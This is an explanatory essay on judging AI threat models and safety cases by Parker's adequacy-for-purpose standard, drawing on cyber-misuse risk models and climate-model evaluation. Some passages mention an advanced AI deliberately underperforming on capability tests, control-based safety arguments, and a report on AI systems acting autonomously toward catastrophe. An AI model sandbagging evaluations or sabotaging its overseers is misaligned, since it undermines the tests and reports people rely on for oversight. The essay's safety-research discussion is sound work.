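# Judging AI threat models and safety cases by adequacy for purpose

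## What are AI threat models and safety cases, and what are they used for?

An AI threat model describes how an AI system could contribute to serious harm. It specifies who or what would cause the harm, by which steps, and under which conditions. A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. In it, a developer argues that the harms described in the threat model will not happen, or not often enough to matter. Most threat models and safety cases concern catastrophic dangers, such as attacks on power or water supplies, biological weapons, and AI systems that work against the people running them.

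A risk model is a threat model with likelihood and severity estimates for its steps. A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the risks its AI systems pose, and it doesn't have to conclude that the systems are safe.

People in the field use these words loosely. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe risk modelling as two exercises done together: laying out the causal path from a source of danger to a harm, and estimating how likely and how bad each path is. They keep "threat modelling" for cases with an adversary who means to do harm, such as a criminal or a terrorist. AI developers tend to use it more widely. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, threat models are "the specific ways that models might pose threats", which takes in an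 AI system that does damage without any human intending it. The wider sense suits AI better, because several of the most discussed dangers have no human villain. (Developers also call the AI systems themselves "models", which does not help.)

### A threat model taken apart

Take a person who can program a little but knows nothing about breaking into computers, and who uses an AI system to attack a water company. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work with a scenario of this kind, in which a "technical non-expert" finds and exploits weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. (They call it a risk model, though it carries no estimates.) With a few invented details, it comes apart like this:

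| Part | In this example |
| --- | --- |
| Actor | One technical non-expert who wants a ransom |
| Steps | Get the AI system to help; find a flaw in the company's software; turn the flaw into a way in; interrupt the service |
| Required capabilities | The AI system must supply the skills the person lacks, above all spotting vulnerable code and working out how to exploit it |
| Defences | The company's software updates and network monitoring; the AI developer's efforts to make the system refuse and to catch misuse |
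| Harm | Lost water supply, repair costs, possibly illness |

Someone assessing an AI system will look hardest at its capabilities. The usual term is uplift, the extra ability that access to an AI system gives a person attempting a task. Uplift has to be measured against a baseline, since a search engine helps hackers too. Goemans and colleagues set this baseline by sorting attackers into tiers. An AI system uplifts a non-expert if it raises that person's performance to at least the next tier, that of a cybersecurity apprentice.

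Analysts treat the victim's defences differently from the AI developer's safeguards. An attacker may get around the developer's safeguards or use an AI system that anyone can download and modify. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) therefore leave those safeguards out and assume that attackers can use all of the system's capabilities.

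Murray and colleagues also show how a threat model becomes a risk model. They built nine of them, from amateur email fraud up to espionage by the most capable states. Each one combines four quantities:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The attacker has to succeed at every step, so the third quantity is itself the product of the chances of success at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 amateurs each make two attempts a year and that each success costs the victim $50,000. An attempt has three steps, with chances of 10%, 10% and 50%, each given that the earlier steps have worked. Then 0.5% of attempts succeed, which makes ten successes a year and an expected annual damage of $500,000. If an AI system raised the first two chances to 20%, the expected damage would rise fourfold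 to $2 million, even though each successful attack would still cost the victim $50,000.

In the real exercise, Murray and colleagues used ranges instead of single numbers. They first estimated each quantity assuming attackers got no real help from AI, then estimated how it would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, and language models playing the part of experts gave estimates at larger scale. A computer simulation combined these estimates into a spread of possible losses. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the expected damage.

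### A safety case in three lines

Goemans and colleagues write their safety case in a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. Cut down to three lines, a safety case that answers the threat to the water company looks like this:

- Claim: the AI system cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
- Argument: a system that could do so would also do well on practice exercises that call for the same skills.
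- Evidence: on two sets of such exercises, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them, the system scored below the apprentice's mark.

The exercises are "capture the flag" problems, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. They are easy to mark, since the solver either finds the string or does not.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the second line. Testing the claim directly would mean letting amateurs try to attack a real water company, so the developer substitutes a claim about exercises. This works only if the exercises resemble the real task closely enough. Goemans and colleagues include that assumption in the safety case as a separate claim that needs its own support. They also list "defeaters", or ways the argument could fail. The testers may be under commercial pressure to pick exercises that the system does badly on, or may not know the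 best techniques for getting good performance out of it. A more advanced system might even underperform on purpose. A full safety case has to address each of these, so the three lines grow into a large tree of claims.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, list four components of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Scope means the conditions under which the argument holds. For example, the same test results support a weaker conclusion if the developer has released the system for download than if it runs the system on its own servers, because it cannot switch off downloaded copies when a new kind of attack appears. Buhl and colleagues add that readers should presume the system unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

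An argument from lack of ability, like the one above, is only one type. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four:

- inability: the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting;
- control: it could not do so given the restrictions and monitoring around it;
- trustworthiness: it could, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend;
- deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge it to be safe.

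They expected developers to move down this list as AI systems became more capable. Once a system passes the exercises, the three-line case no longer works, and the developer must argue that something would still stop the amateur. Anthropic's plan for known types of chemical and biological weapons is already of this second type. It relies on software that screens for dangerous requests, extra access for vetted users only, and security measures around the system.

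In the approach Clymer and colleagues describe, a developer starts from the vague claim that its AI systems will not cause a catastrophe, breaks it into specific threat models, and argues against each one. The quality of the resulting safety case therefore depends on the list of threats, since a developer could answer every threat on it convincingly and still have missed one. Touzet and colleagues warn against treating a safety case as a substitute for a thorough search for dangers, because a risk modeller tries to map the paths to harm, while someone writing a safety case looks for the smallest body of evidence that makes the conclusion credible.

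### Where the two forms came from

Threat modelling began in security engineering. Adam Shostack's *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling* describes a 1994 textbook by Edward Amoroso as one of the better-known early attempts to structure the activity. Amoroso used attack trees, which are diagrams of the steps an attacker has to complete. In 1999 Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote the first documented method at Microsoft. Shostack later ran the company's threat modelling, and his 2008 paper *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* describes the method it used then. Engineers drew a diagram of how data moved through a product, went through a list of threats for each part, chose a remedy for each threat, and checked the result. Most had little security training, and Shostack found that advice such as "think like an attacker" meant nothing to many of them.

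Safety cases come from British nuclear regulation. The consultancy Risktec, in *Regulatory reform*, traces the concept to the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, under which companies need a licence to run a nuclear site. According to Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, one licence condition requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and others require arrangements for writing safety cases and for reviewing them periodically.

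According to Buhl and colleagues, other industries followed after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s drew criticism of how they were regulated. Regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally told companies which design rules to obey, and critics said this gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Safety cases make companies responsible for that examination. Defence, aerospace and self-driving vehicles later adopted the practice, though critics dispute how much it improves safety.

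### Who writes them for AI, and how much they publish

Much of the public writing on AI threat models and safety cases comes from outside AI companies. Murray and Touzet work at SaferAI, a research organisation concerned with AI risk management. Goemans and colleagues come from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Their publications on safety cases are largely templates and sketches. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it was not yet feasible to produce a complete safety case covering every risk from a leading AI system over its whole life.

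In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, an independent party reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator decides. By then, developers had mostly published safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for assessing and reducing risk, whereas a safety case concerns one system. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) read the frameworks of twelve companies. Only Meta and xAI gave concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways, and the most detailed was xAI's five-step account of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. No company attached probabilities or severities to its risk models. Six other companies had promised frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul but had not published them.

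These findings probably understate what developers disclose. Stelling and colleagues left out research papers and the technical documents that accompany new AI systems, and they scored a May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy that contained no risk reports. Anthropic published its first one that October as a trial. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's AI systems acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic now commits itself to a risk report every three to six months. Each has to set out the threat models, the evidence about what the AI systems can do and tend to do, the protections in place, and the risk that remains. (Some jurisdictions now also place legal duties on developers to describe how they manage such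 risks.)

A risk report differs from a safety case in what its author has to conclude. Anthropic's policy allows a risk report to find significant risk, and calls for the company to explain whether the benefits justify it. Goemans and colleagues leave benefits out of the safety case because, in their view, someone else has already weighed them in deciding how much risk is acceptable. In practice the two documents can look alike. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 report in which the company argues that catastrophic risk from AI systems automating research is very low, and such an argument makes up most of a safety case. METR has also written its own risk report, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the danger from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

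### Four jobs and one question

People want these documents for several reasons, and four jobs come up repeatedly:

- Setting priorities. A government, a funder or a security team has to decide which dangers deserve money and attention first.
- Red-teaming and test design. Red-teaming means deliberately searching for ways in which a system or a plan can fail, and the searchers need to know what to try.
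- Communication. Someone who understands a danger has to explain it to people who do not, or show other experts exactly where they disagree.
- Deployment decisions. A company or a regulator has to decide whether to release an AI system, and under what restrictions.

A threat model or safety case that works for one purpose may not work for another. Murray and colleagues hope that work like theirs will help defenders, test designers, developers and regulators, but they advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. They published the figures anyway because experts can more easily find exactly where they disagree when they have a number to dispute.

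Threat models are hard to judge the way we judge weather forecasts, by whether the predicted event happens. Most of the events in AI threat models have not happened, and the people who write them hope to prevent those events. If the water company reads the threat model, repairs its software and is not attacked, that does not show whether the threat model was wrong or whether it worked. So is a good threat model one that predicts correctly, or one that serves its purpose?

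The two cyber studies show how the answers can differ. Murray and colleagues dropped amateur attacks on critical infrastructure from their list because hobbyists generally cannot carry them out, while Goemans and colleagues built their worked example around just such an attack. Both choices make sense. An estimate of yearly losses should focus on attacks that people actually attempt. But an argument that an AI system is too weak to be dangerous should start with the least demanding ways of causing harm, because a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with anything harder.

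A reviewer put a version of the question to Shostack, asking for evidence that Microsoft's approaches were the right ones. He made no such claim and did not think there were right or wrong approaches, "only ones that are more or less useful". The philosopher of science Wendy Parker has developed a similar idea precisely for scientific models, which she calls adequacy for purpose. Neither Shostack nor the AI researchers above use her terms, and whether her account applies to threat models depends on what it requires of a model.

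## What does it mean for a model to be adequate for a purpose?

Parker developed her account in a debate about what scientists learn when a climate model's output matches their observations. Modellers often say that such a match "validates" the model. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, objected to the word. They were writing about computer simulations that governments use to make decisions, such as simulations of how waste from a nuclear disposal site would spread through the ground. They argued that nobody can prove such a simulation is true, because it always rests on incomplete measurements and on assumptions that may not hold in the next case.

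A match with observations does not prove that a model is true. Oreskes and colleagues give the example of someone who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. A friend who finds them at home cannot conclude that it is raining, since they may have decided to work through a sunny day. Likewise, a true model would match the observations, but a false one might too. Two of its errors may cancel out, or an error in the inputs may be too small to notice over the years on record but grow large over the much longer period the forecast must cover.

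Matches still count for something. Oreskes and colleagues call this support "confirmation" and say that it comes in degrees and is always partial. They also thought that the word "validation" encouraged people to assume a good result. One group of scientists had defined the first step of validating a model as developing a strategy for demonstrating that it complied with regulations. (A developer writing a safety case for its own AI system could easily start in the same place.)

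### What a good match confirms

Lloyd and Parker (2009), in *Confirmation and Climate Models*, disagreed about what a match with observations supports when it gives partial support. Elisabeth Lloyd, who opened the exchange, thought that people underrated the evidence for climate models. She argued that if a model reproduces rainfall, winds and ocean temperatures as well as the warming of the twentieth century, these successes together support it more than any one of them alone, because accuracy on one variable does not usually guarantee equal accuracy on another. One especially impressive success is that models matched observed changes in the height of the tropopause, the boundary between the lower and the upper atmosphere, even though modellers had not used that information to build or adjust them.

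Lloyd counted two further kinds of support. When models that differ in many of their assumptions agree on a result, that is a reason to trust what they have in common. Scientists can also check a model's ingredients separately, for example by measuring clouds to test its formula for clouds. Lloyd thought all this evidence confirms "the simulation model itself", rather than the physical theories that went into it.

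Parker (2009), in *Confirmation and adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*, replied that a good match might instead confirm the hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose. As she has since explained, modellers usually know from the start that their model is false in places. The climate models that Lloyd discusses divide the atmosphere into blocks 100 to 300 kilometres across. Most clouds are far smaller, so modellers replace them with a formula for their overall effect. It makes little sense to gather evidence that such a model is true, but evidence can help to settle whether it is good enough for working out if greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950.

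The difference is smaller than it looks, since Lloyd also says that people judge a model's representation of the climate relative to their purposes. But one of her examples shows why the difference still matters. The climate researcher Jeffrey Kiehl compared eleven models that all simulated the twentieth century well. They differed by up to a factor of two in how sensitive the climate is to changes in the atmosphere, and by up to a factor of three in the effect of aerosols, airborne particles that can cool or warm the climate. A model with too sensitive a climate can still match the record if its aerosols cool too much.

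Lloyd took Kiehl's finding as good news because the models all gave greenhouse gases a large role and kept matching the record while so much else in them varied. That seems right if the purpose is to find out whether greenhouse gases cause warming. But the matches are much weaker evidence that a model can predict how many degrees of warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will bring, since models that give different answers all match the record. Simply calling the models "confirmed" hides this distinction. Kiehl thought the differences between models would matter less in projections, because the contribution of greenhouse gases would become so large.

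They may also come to trust results that nobody has checked. This could be called "confidence creep", a phrase from Parker (2017), *Let's not confirm (or falsify) our models*, where she suggests that testing hypotheses about adequacy helps to prevent it. She adds that the change of target affects which performance measures an evaluator should choose.

Currie (2017), in *From Models-as-fictions to Models-as-tools*, comes to a similar view from engineering. Engineers use models to design things that do not exist yet, and it is unclear what a model of an unbuilt bridge should resemble. In some of these cases, the model only has to produce the outputs the designers need. This challenges a common view among philosophers, that a model teaches us about the world by resembling some part of it. Currie concludes that models are tools, which people put to particular uses in particular contexts.

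Similarly, the water company can already find out whether the threat model's description of the attack helps its engineers spot a flaw, even though nobody can yet compare that description with a real attack.

### Parker's definitions

Parker gave the idea exact definitions in 2020. She defines a purpose as a goal, such as predicting, explaining or teaching something. The people who use a model often ultimately want something practical, like protection from floods, and the model supplies knowledge that helps them get it. A goal can include conditions on how they reach it. For example, a forecaster may want to be right for roughly the right reasons. Goals tend to be vague, so an evaluator has to decide what would count as success before judging the model.

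Parker then distinguishes two kinds of adequacy. For a model M and a purpose P:

- M is adequate for P in an instance I if and only if using M in I achieves P.
- M is adequate for P in a context of use C if and only if, in instances of type C, using M is very likely to achieve P.

An instance is one occasion when a particular person uses the model in a particular way and in particular circumstances. A context of use is a type of such occasion.

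One of Parker's examples is a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level along a coast when a hurricane is near. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to predict whether the water at certain places will rise above dangerous levels in the next 48 hours. If they use the model during one hurricane and predict correctly, it was adequate in that instance, even if they were lucky. For the model to be adequate in their context of use, they must be very likely to predict correctly whenever they use it in their usual way and circumstances, which include a climate like today's and computers that have power. Parker doubts that luck could produce such reliability over more than a few occasions. A model that almost always works probably has features that make it work, such as a good enough representation of how wind and water behave.

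Under both definitions, a model's adequacy depends on what happens, or would happen, when people use it. A model can therefore be adequate before anyone has good reason to think so, or inadequate while everyone trusts it.

Anyone applying the definition for contexts has to decide how often the model may fail, because Parker attaches no number to "very likely". They also have to choose a context. A model might fail for its present users but succeed for better-trained users with better data, and Parker allows both judgements as long as the evaluator states the context.

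Adequacy is all or nothing, which suits a goal that people either achieve or do not, such as identifying the source of a contaminant in a river. Other goals can be achieved to different degrees, and Parker defines fitness for these. Her example is a model for improving Illinois high school students' knowledge of world geography. The possible achievements form a ranking {Pmin, …, Pmax}, from the smallest improvement that would count as success to the largest that anyone wants. A model is fitter if it is adequate for a higher-ranked achievement.

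Because fitness builds on adequacy, a reliable model can be fitter than one with a higher average benefit. In an invented example, a globe almost always raises a class's test score by about 5 points and an interactive map almost always raises it by about 10, so the map is fitter. A computer game raises the score by 30 points in half of all classes and does nothing in the rest. Its average of 15 points is the highest of the three, but in the context of use it is not adequate even for the smallest improvement, because it so often produces none. A school board that cared only about the average across all its classes could reasonably prefer the game, but it would then have a different purpose and should say so.

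### A model has to suit more than its subject

A model can represent its subject very accurately and still be useless to its user. Parker therefore describes a problem space with five parts: the target (what the model represents), the user, the method of use, the circumstances, and the goal. The first four limit how the user can reach the goal, and an adequate model lets the user reach it within those limits.

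She gives examples of models that fail for reasons other than a poor match with the target:

- User: a set of equations describes something very accurately, but the equations are so complex that the people who want an explanation cannot find one in them.
- Circumstances: a physical model for teaching is so sensitive that vibrations in its surroundings stop it from working.
- Method: a computer model contains a simplification that amplifies the errors scientists commonly make when they estimate the starting conditions from data.

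In the last example, the simplification is part of how the model represents its target, but whether it does any harm depends on how scientists estimate the starting conditions. The same model might predict well if they estimated them differently. So we cannot settle how a model should represent the world before considering how people will use it. Parker also doesn't think the model must be changed to fix the problem, since improving the estimation method may be easier.

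Very different models can be adequate even when all five parts are fixed. Suppose two scientists want to know whether a new drug will relieve certain symptoms better than an existing one. One tests it on mice, and the other simulates how its molecules bind to molecules involved in the disease. Both could get the right answer. The mice would be adequate partly because they share certain biochemical pathways with humans, though it also helps if they are easy to house. The simulation would be adequate because it gets the chemistry right.

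### How to judge adequacy: the Rhine delta

The Dutch government had to choose water policies for the Rhine delta without knowing how much the climate would change by the end of the century. To help, Haasnoot, van Deursen and colleagues (*Fit for purpose?*, 2014) built a model that compares "adaptation pathways", which are sequences of policy actions. *Anticipating change*, Haasnoot's doctoral thesis, lays out the most promising pathways like the lines of a metro map, with options for changing between them. The model's purpose was to screen and rank policies, and a more complex model could then supply detailed information.

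Parker uses this study as a running example, partly because Haasnoot and colleagues considered more than accuracy. The officials had a five-year programme to explore their options, and the method required running many policies through many possible futures, so a slow model would have been inadequate however accurate it was. Haasnoot and colleagues also valued a model that was transparent and easy to adapt, because they wanted to explore policies together with the people affected.

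A model's design is one source of evidence about whether it is adequate, and sometimes it is enough to rule the model out. Parker's example is a climate model that treats the ocean as a slab with no internal motion, which cannot be used to learn how the ocean's internal movements will change. The evaluators of the Rhine delta model checked that it included the relevant variables and ran fast enough. Passing a check like this is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model can contain all the right parts and combine them badly.

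Evaluators can also test a model's components. Engineers sometimes specify in advance how accurate a component must be, for example that its results must stay within 5% of the observed values. One component of the Rhine model calculates how water is distributed. The evaluators ran it for past years and checked whether it put the water levels of some important lakes on the correct side of the threshold at which significant damage begins. An error of a few centimetres would not have mattered far from the threshold, but a smaller error close to it could have.

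The most convincing evidence would come from a direct test, in which people use the model for its actual job on a sample of occasions and count how often they succeed. This works well for a model that predicts the output of wind turbines, if the sample is large and doesn't consist mainly of days that are easy to predict. It was impossible for the Rhine delta, because the model covers many possible climates and at most one of them will occur. In other cases a direct test is possible but undesirable. For example, directly testing a model of how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor would mean waiting for an accident.

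They can instead test the model indirectly, by checking how well it simulates the spread of other materials in other places. How much they learn depends on how similar the places are. If the test sites are fairly flat and the reactor stands among hills, good results are only weak evidence. (The hacking exercises in the water company's safety case have the same limitation, although they test an AI system rather than a model of a threat.) The evaluators of the Rhine model changed features of the dikes in the simulation and checked whether experts and stakeholders found the resulting fall in flood damage plausible. This method can reveal gross mistakes, but not mistakes that the experts share with the modellers.

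Finally, the evaluator has to combine all this evidence. Haasnoot and colleagues wrote yes-or-no questions based on how accurate the model needed to be, answered yes to them, and concluded that the model was fit for its purpose. Parker points out that they never explain why answering yes to these questions is enough. She offers no general rule for combining evidence either. In practice, evaluators become more or less confident as each piece of evidence comes in, without calculating anything.

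Turning a vague purpose into questions that a model can fail is still real progress, because a critic can then say which question is missing or too easy. It does not guarantee a verdict. Parker (2024), in *Model Evaluation*, lists scarce observations, opaque models and uncertainty about how to measure quality among the obstacles, and accepts that evaluators sometimes cannot reach a confident conclusion. (The philosopher Joel Katzav thinks this happens so often with climate models that evaluators should ask a less demanding question about them.)

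### How this differs from checking accuracy

Judging a model's adequacy for a purpose takes more information than judging its representational accuracy, which only requires comparing the model with its target. The evaluator also has to know about the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal, and may be uncertain about any of them. But they can ignore errors that have no bearing on the goal. An overall accuracy score is of little use to them because it mixes those errors with the ones that matter.

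An evaluator can't judge adequacy by checking a model one feature at a time and adding up what it gets right and wrong, as they could for accuracy, because the importance of one error can depend on another. In the earlier invented example, 1,000 amateur attackers succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts and did $500,000 of damage a year. Suppose these are the true figures, and an analyst wrongly believes there are 2,000 attackers who succeed 0.25% of the time. Two of the analyst's four quantities are then wrong by a factor of two, but the errors cancel and the total is still $500,000. Neither error matters if the purpose is to estimate that total. But the model is inadequate for finding out how well water companies' defences work, because it makes them look twice as good as they are.

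Parker's point applies to errors that compensate for each other systematically, and the same example shows why that condition matters. Suppose that AI systems lead another 1,000 amateurs to attempt attacks, with the same number of attempts and the same chance of success as the others. The true damage doubles to $1 million. Even if the analyst counts the newcomers correctly, the model now has 3,000 attackers instead of 2,000 and gives $750,000. The errors cancelled only under the original conditions, and people write AI threat models largely because they expect conditions to change.

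The user's method can also compensate for a model's errors. Weather forecasters correct their models' output for known biases, so an error in the raw output may not harm the forecast.

Since a model can be adequate in several ways, evaluators may not know what result to expect from a test. If a model is an accurate representation, its results should fit accurate observations of every feature it represents. An adequate model might fit all of them closely, or it might have large errors on two features that offset each other. Evaluators can therefore conclude little from a large error in one variable until they have a hypothesis about how the model could be adequate. This makes testing harder, but it also lets evaluators learn from a test both how the model works and whether it is adequate.

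The setting of the test also matters. An accurate representation should fit the observations wherever and whenever someone tests it, but a model may be adequate for a purpose only in some settings. For example, a weather model may be adequate for forecasters who start with a full set of measurements but not for those who start with fewer, so testing it with one group may not show whether it is adequate for the other.

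### One threat model, two users

Parker does not discuss AI threat models, so applying her problem space to them goes beyond what she claims. The fit is fairly natural, though. Suppose that a team of analysts writes up the non-expert's attack on the water company, with rough estimates for each step. They give the document to a government official who divides a budget for cyber defence between water, hospitals and local councils. They also give it to a regulator who must decide whether a developer may release a new AI system. The five parts might look like this:

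| Part | Official setting a budget | Regulator deciding on a release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Yearly losses from attacks on water companies by people using any AI system they can get | What this one AI system, with its safeguards, would add to a non-expert's ability to attack a water company |
| User | A generalist with little knowledge of computer security | Technical staff who can question the developer's evidence |
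| Method | Compare the expected losses with those in similar documents about hospitals and councils | Turn each step into a test, and compare the system's results with the level of a cybersecurity apprentice |
| Circumstances | Little time and poor data, but another budget next year | The developer supplies most of the evidence and wants to release; if it offers the system for download, nobody can recall the copies |
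| Goal | Put the three sectors in the right order | Decide correctly whether the system would raise a non-expert to the apprentice's level |

Some errors would harm neither the official's decision nor the regulator's. If the analysts' method overestimated the number of attackers tenfold in all three sectors, the official would still rank the sectors correctly. The number of attackers doesn't affect the regulator's decision, because the regulator is asking what the system adds to one person's skills.

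An omission could be more serious. Suppose the analysts describe only attackers who look for software flaws, and forget those who use AI to write messages that trick employees into giving away passwords. If criminals use such messages about equally against all three sectors, the official's loss estimates will all be too low, but their ranking may well be right. The regulator, though, would test only the system's ability to find software flaws. A system that did badly on those tests but was excellent at writing deceptive messages would pass, even though it could let a non-expert skip the step the tests cover.

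The regulator needs a longer document that covers every plausible way an attacker could get in, with enough detail about each to design a test. But the official has two more such documents to read before the budget meeting, and forty pages of this detail might leave them unable to rank the sectors.

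## How do climate scientists judge models of a future they cannot observe?

People need the results of climate models and AI threat models long before anyone can compare those results with what happens. Climate scientists avoid part of this problem by making projections, which predict what the climate would do if emissions followed a given path. They don't have to forecast energy policy, but they still have to decide which models to trust about the climate's response.

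### The models that ran hot

Every few years, most of the groups that build large climate models run the same set of simulations and put the results in a shared database. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that reviews climate research, draws on these results for its reports. Parker (2024), in *Climate Science*, describes how the panel has usually turned them into a range for future warming. It weights every model equally, which climate scientists call "model democracy", then fits a bell curve to the results and takes the middle 90%. Because all the models have flaws, the panel claims only that the actual warming has at least a 66% chance of falling within that range.

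The panel fell back on equal weights because there was no agreed way to measure how much better one model was than another for a given prediction. Equal weights also let it avoid publicly rating a country's flagship model below others.

The arrangement ran into trouble with the generation of models called CMIP6, which fed into the IPCC's 2021 report. Many of them projected far more warming than expected. These "hot models" tended to have a high climate sensitivity, which is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. For decades scientists had thought that the sensitivity was probably between 1.5 and 4.5°C. In 2020, Sherwood and colleagues combined the temperature record, traces of ancient climates and studies of physical processes, and narrowed the range. The IPCC followed them closely:

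| Estimate of climate sensitivity | Likely range (at least 66%) | Very likely range (at least 90%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.6–4.1°C | 2.2–4.9°C |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | 2–5°C |

Of the CMIP6 models, 18% had a climate sensitivity above 5°C and 27% were more sensitive than any model of the previous generation, according to *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), a Carbon Brief guest article by climate researchers.

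The hot models did well on the usual checks against past climate, and scientists considered them an improvement on earlier ones. Parker traces the dilemma to what she calls the mirror view, on which a model is better the more closely it matches the whole climate. A model can score well on average and still be badly wrong in the one respect that matters, so several groups of scientists ran narrower tests. One test compared simulated and observed temperatures for 1981–2017, and many of the hot models did badly. Greenhouse gas levels changed a great deal in that period while other influences on the climate did not, so aerosols could hide much less of a model's excess sensitivity than in the simulations of the whole twentieth century that Kiehl compared.

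For its 2021 estimates of global warming, the IPCC then gave up equal weights and used this procedure:

1. It took three studies that had dropped models or given them less weight when they failed to match observed warming, and averaged the low, middle and high estimates of the three.
2. It ran a much simpler model, called an emulator, whose settings it chose to match the sensitivity range in the table.
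3. It averaged the two sets of results, giving each half the weight.

In the highest-emission scenario, this put the global temperature in 2081–2100 at 2.4 to 4.8°C above its 1995–2014 average. The panel called this range "very likely", where its usual method would have allowed only "likely". Depending on the scenario, the new estimates for 2100 were 0.2 to 0.7°C lower than a plain average of the CMIP6 models.

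The IPCC made this change for surface temperature, ocean warming and sea level, and kept equal weights for almost everything else. It kept them because nobody had a comparable method for the other variables, not because it had shown that the hot models were good at, say, rainfall. But there are also good reasons to use hot models for some purposes. Carbon Brief gives the example of drought in the North American southwest, where projections vary widely for reasons that have little to do with climate sensitivity. Researchers can also study a world with 2°C of warming by using each model's results from the year it reaches 2°C, which a hot model simply reaches sooner. And studying very severe warming, which the IPCC considers very unlikely but does not exclude, requires models that produce it.

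Scientists looked for harder tests because the results surprised them, and they might never have looked if the same models had, by luck, given results in the expected range. Two facts make this less worrying. The case for a lower sensitivity rested partly on evidence from ancient climates, which is separate from the modern temperatures used in the new tests. And the screening rule recommended in Carbon Brief removes models that warm too slowly as well as those that warm too fast.

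### When past fit supports a projection

The hot models had generally matched the past well, so a good match is not enough. Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn (2017), in *Building confidence in climate model projections*, consider three things that might support a long-term projection: the model's fit with observations, its agreement with other models, and its support from background knowledge, such as established physics. They conclude that even all three together do not guarantee that the model is adequate. Each gives a reason for confidence, which further information can strengthen. The evaluator has to spell out the argument that the model is adequate.

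Fit with observations is the easiest of the three to measure and the easiest to misread. Knutti and colleagues (2017) point out that the error in a model's rainfall is easy to calculate, but scientists do not agree on what it implies about the quality of a projection. Climate scientists can't find out by repeatedly checking their projections, as weather forecasters do with forecasts, because no observed period has changes exactly like those expected this century (IPCC *Fourth Assessment Report*, 2007).

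Climate scientists therefore need to argue that a particular match between a model and past observations is relevant. *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (Steele and Werndl, 2013) starts with a precise hypothesis, for example that a model can predict the change in mean surface temperature over the next fifty years to within 0.5 degrees, given a path for emissions. The evaluator then works out what people should already have observed if the hypothesis is true. Many scientists would count past temperature changes as relevant evidence. Past changes in rainfall count only if scientists understand how rainfall and temperature change together.

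Some climate scientists look for a feature of today's climate that depends on the same physical processes as the future change, and give less weight to models that get that feature wrong. But in Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker's *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling* (2020), Parker warns that even a model's impressive record may give little reason for confidence in a new use that depends on other processes or on finer detail.

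Tuning complicates matters. Modellers often adjust an uncertain quantity, such as the effect of aerosols, until the output matches the record. Many climate scientists say that the same record cannot then count as evidence for the model. Steele and Werndl disagree, using the standard rule of probability for comparing hypotheses. The record E supports version A over version B by the ratio

Pr(E given A) / Pr(E given B).

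Suppose version A of a climate model gives the observed record a probability of 0.2, and version B, with different settings, gives it 0.05 (invented numbers). The record then favours A four to one. Modellers also use this comparison to choose A's settings over B's, so tuning and testing can be the same step. This argument removes one objection to using past data, that data used to tune a model cannot also test it. But past data that has no bearing on the future cannot support a model's predictions, whether or not the model was tuned to it.

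Agreement between climate models is hard to interpret. Parker compares it to a jury vote. If eleven jurors judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, which is worse than a single juror. Many climate models also share code or methods, so they aren't independent, and a few dozen of them may be worth only about a dozen separate votes. Near-unanimity is still informative, because models that were right only about half the time would usually split. Models that nearly all agree must therefore be either very reliable or reliably wrong, and we need other evidence to tell which.

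### Local forecasts for Britain

Shared errors are central to the case against UKCP09, a set of climate projections that the British government offered in 2009 to people planning transport, healthcare, water supplies and coastal defences. It gave probabilities for squares 25 kilometres across, such as a 50% chance that central London's average summer rainfall would be 20–30% lower in 2080 with medium emissions. Frigg, Smith and Stainforth argue in *The Myopia of Imperfect Climate Models* (2013) that planners had no good reason to trust such figures.

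The scientists behind UKCP09 began with a global model whose grid squares were about 300 kilometres across. Its equations contain hundreds of parameters, many of which nobody knows exactly. Experts picked the 31 that seemed to matter most and gave a plausible range for each. The team then ran the model 280 times with different values, using a simplified version in which the ocean was a slab without currents. A statistical emulator estimated the results for combinations they had not run, and the team gave more weight to combinations that reproduced past climate better. A regional model supplied finer local detail.

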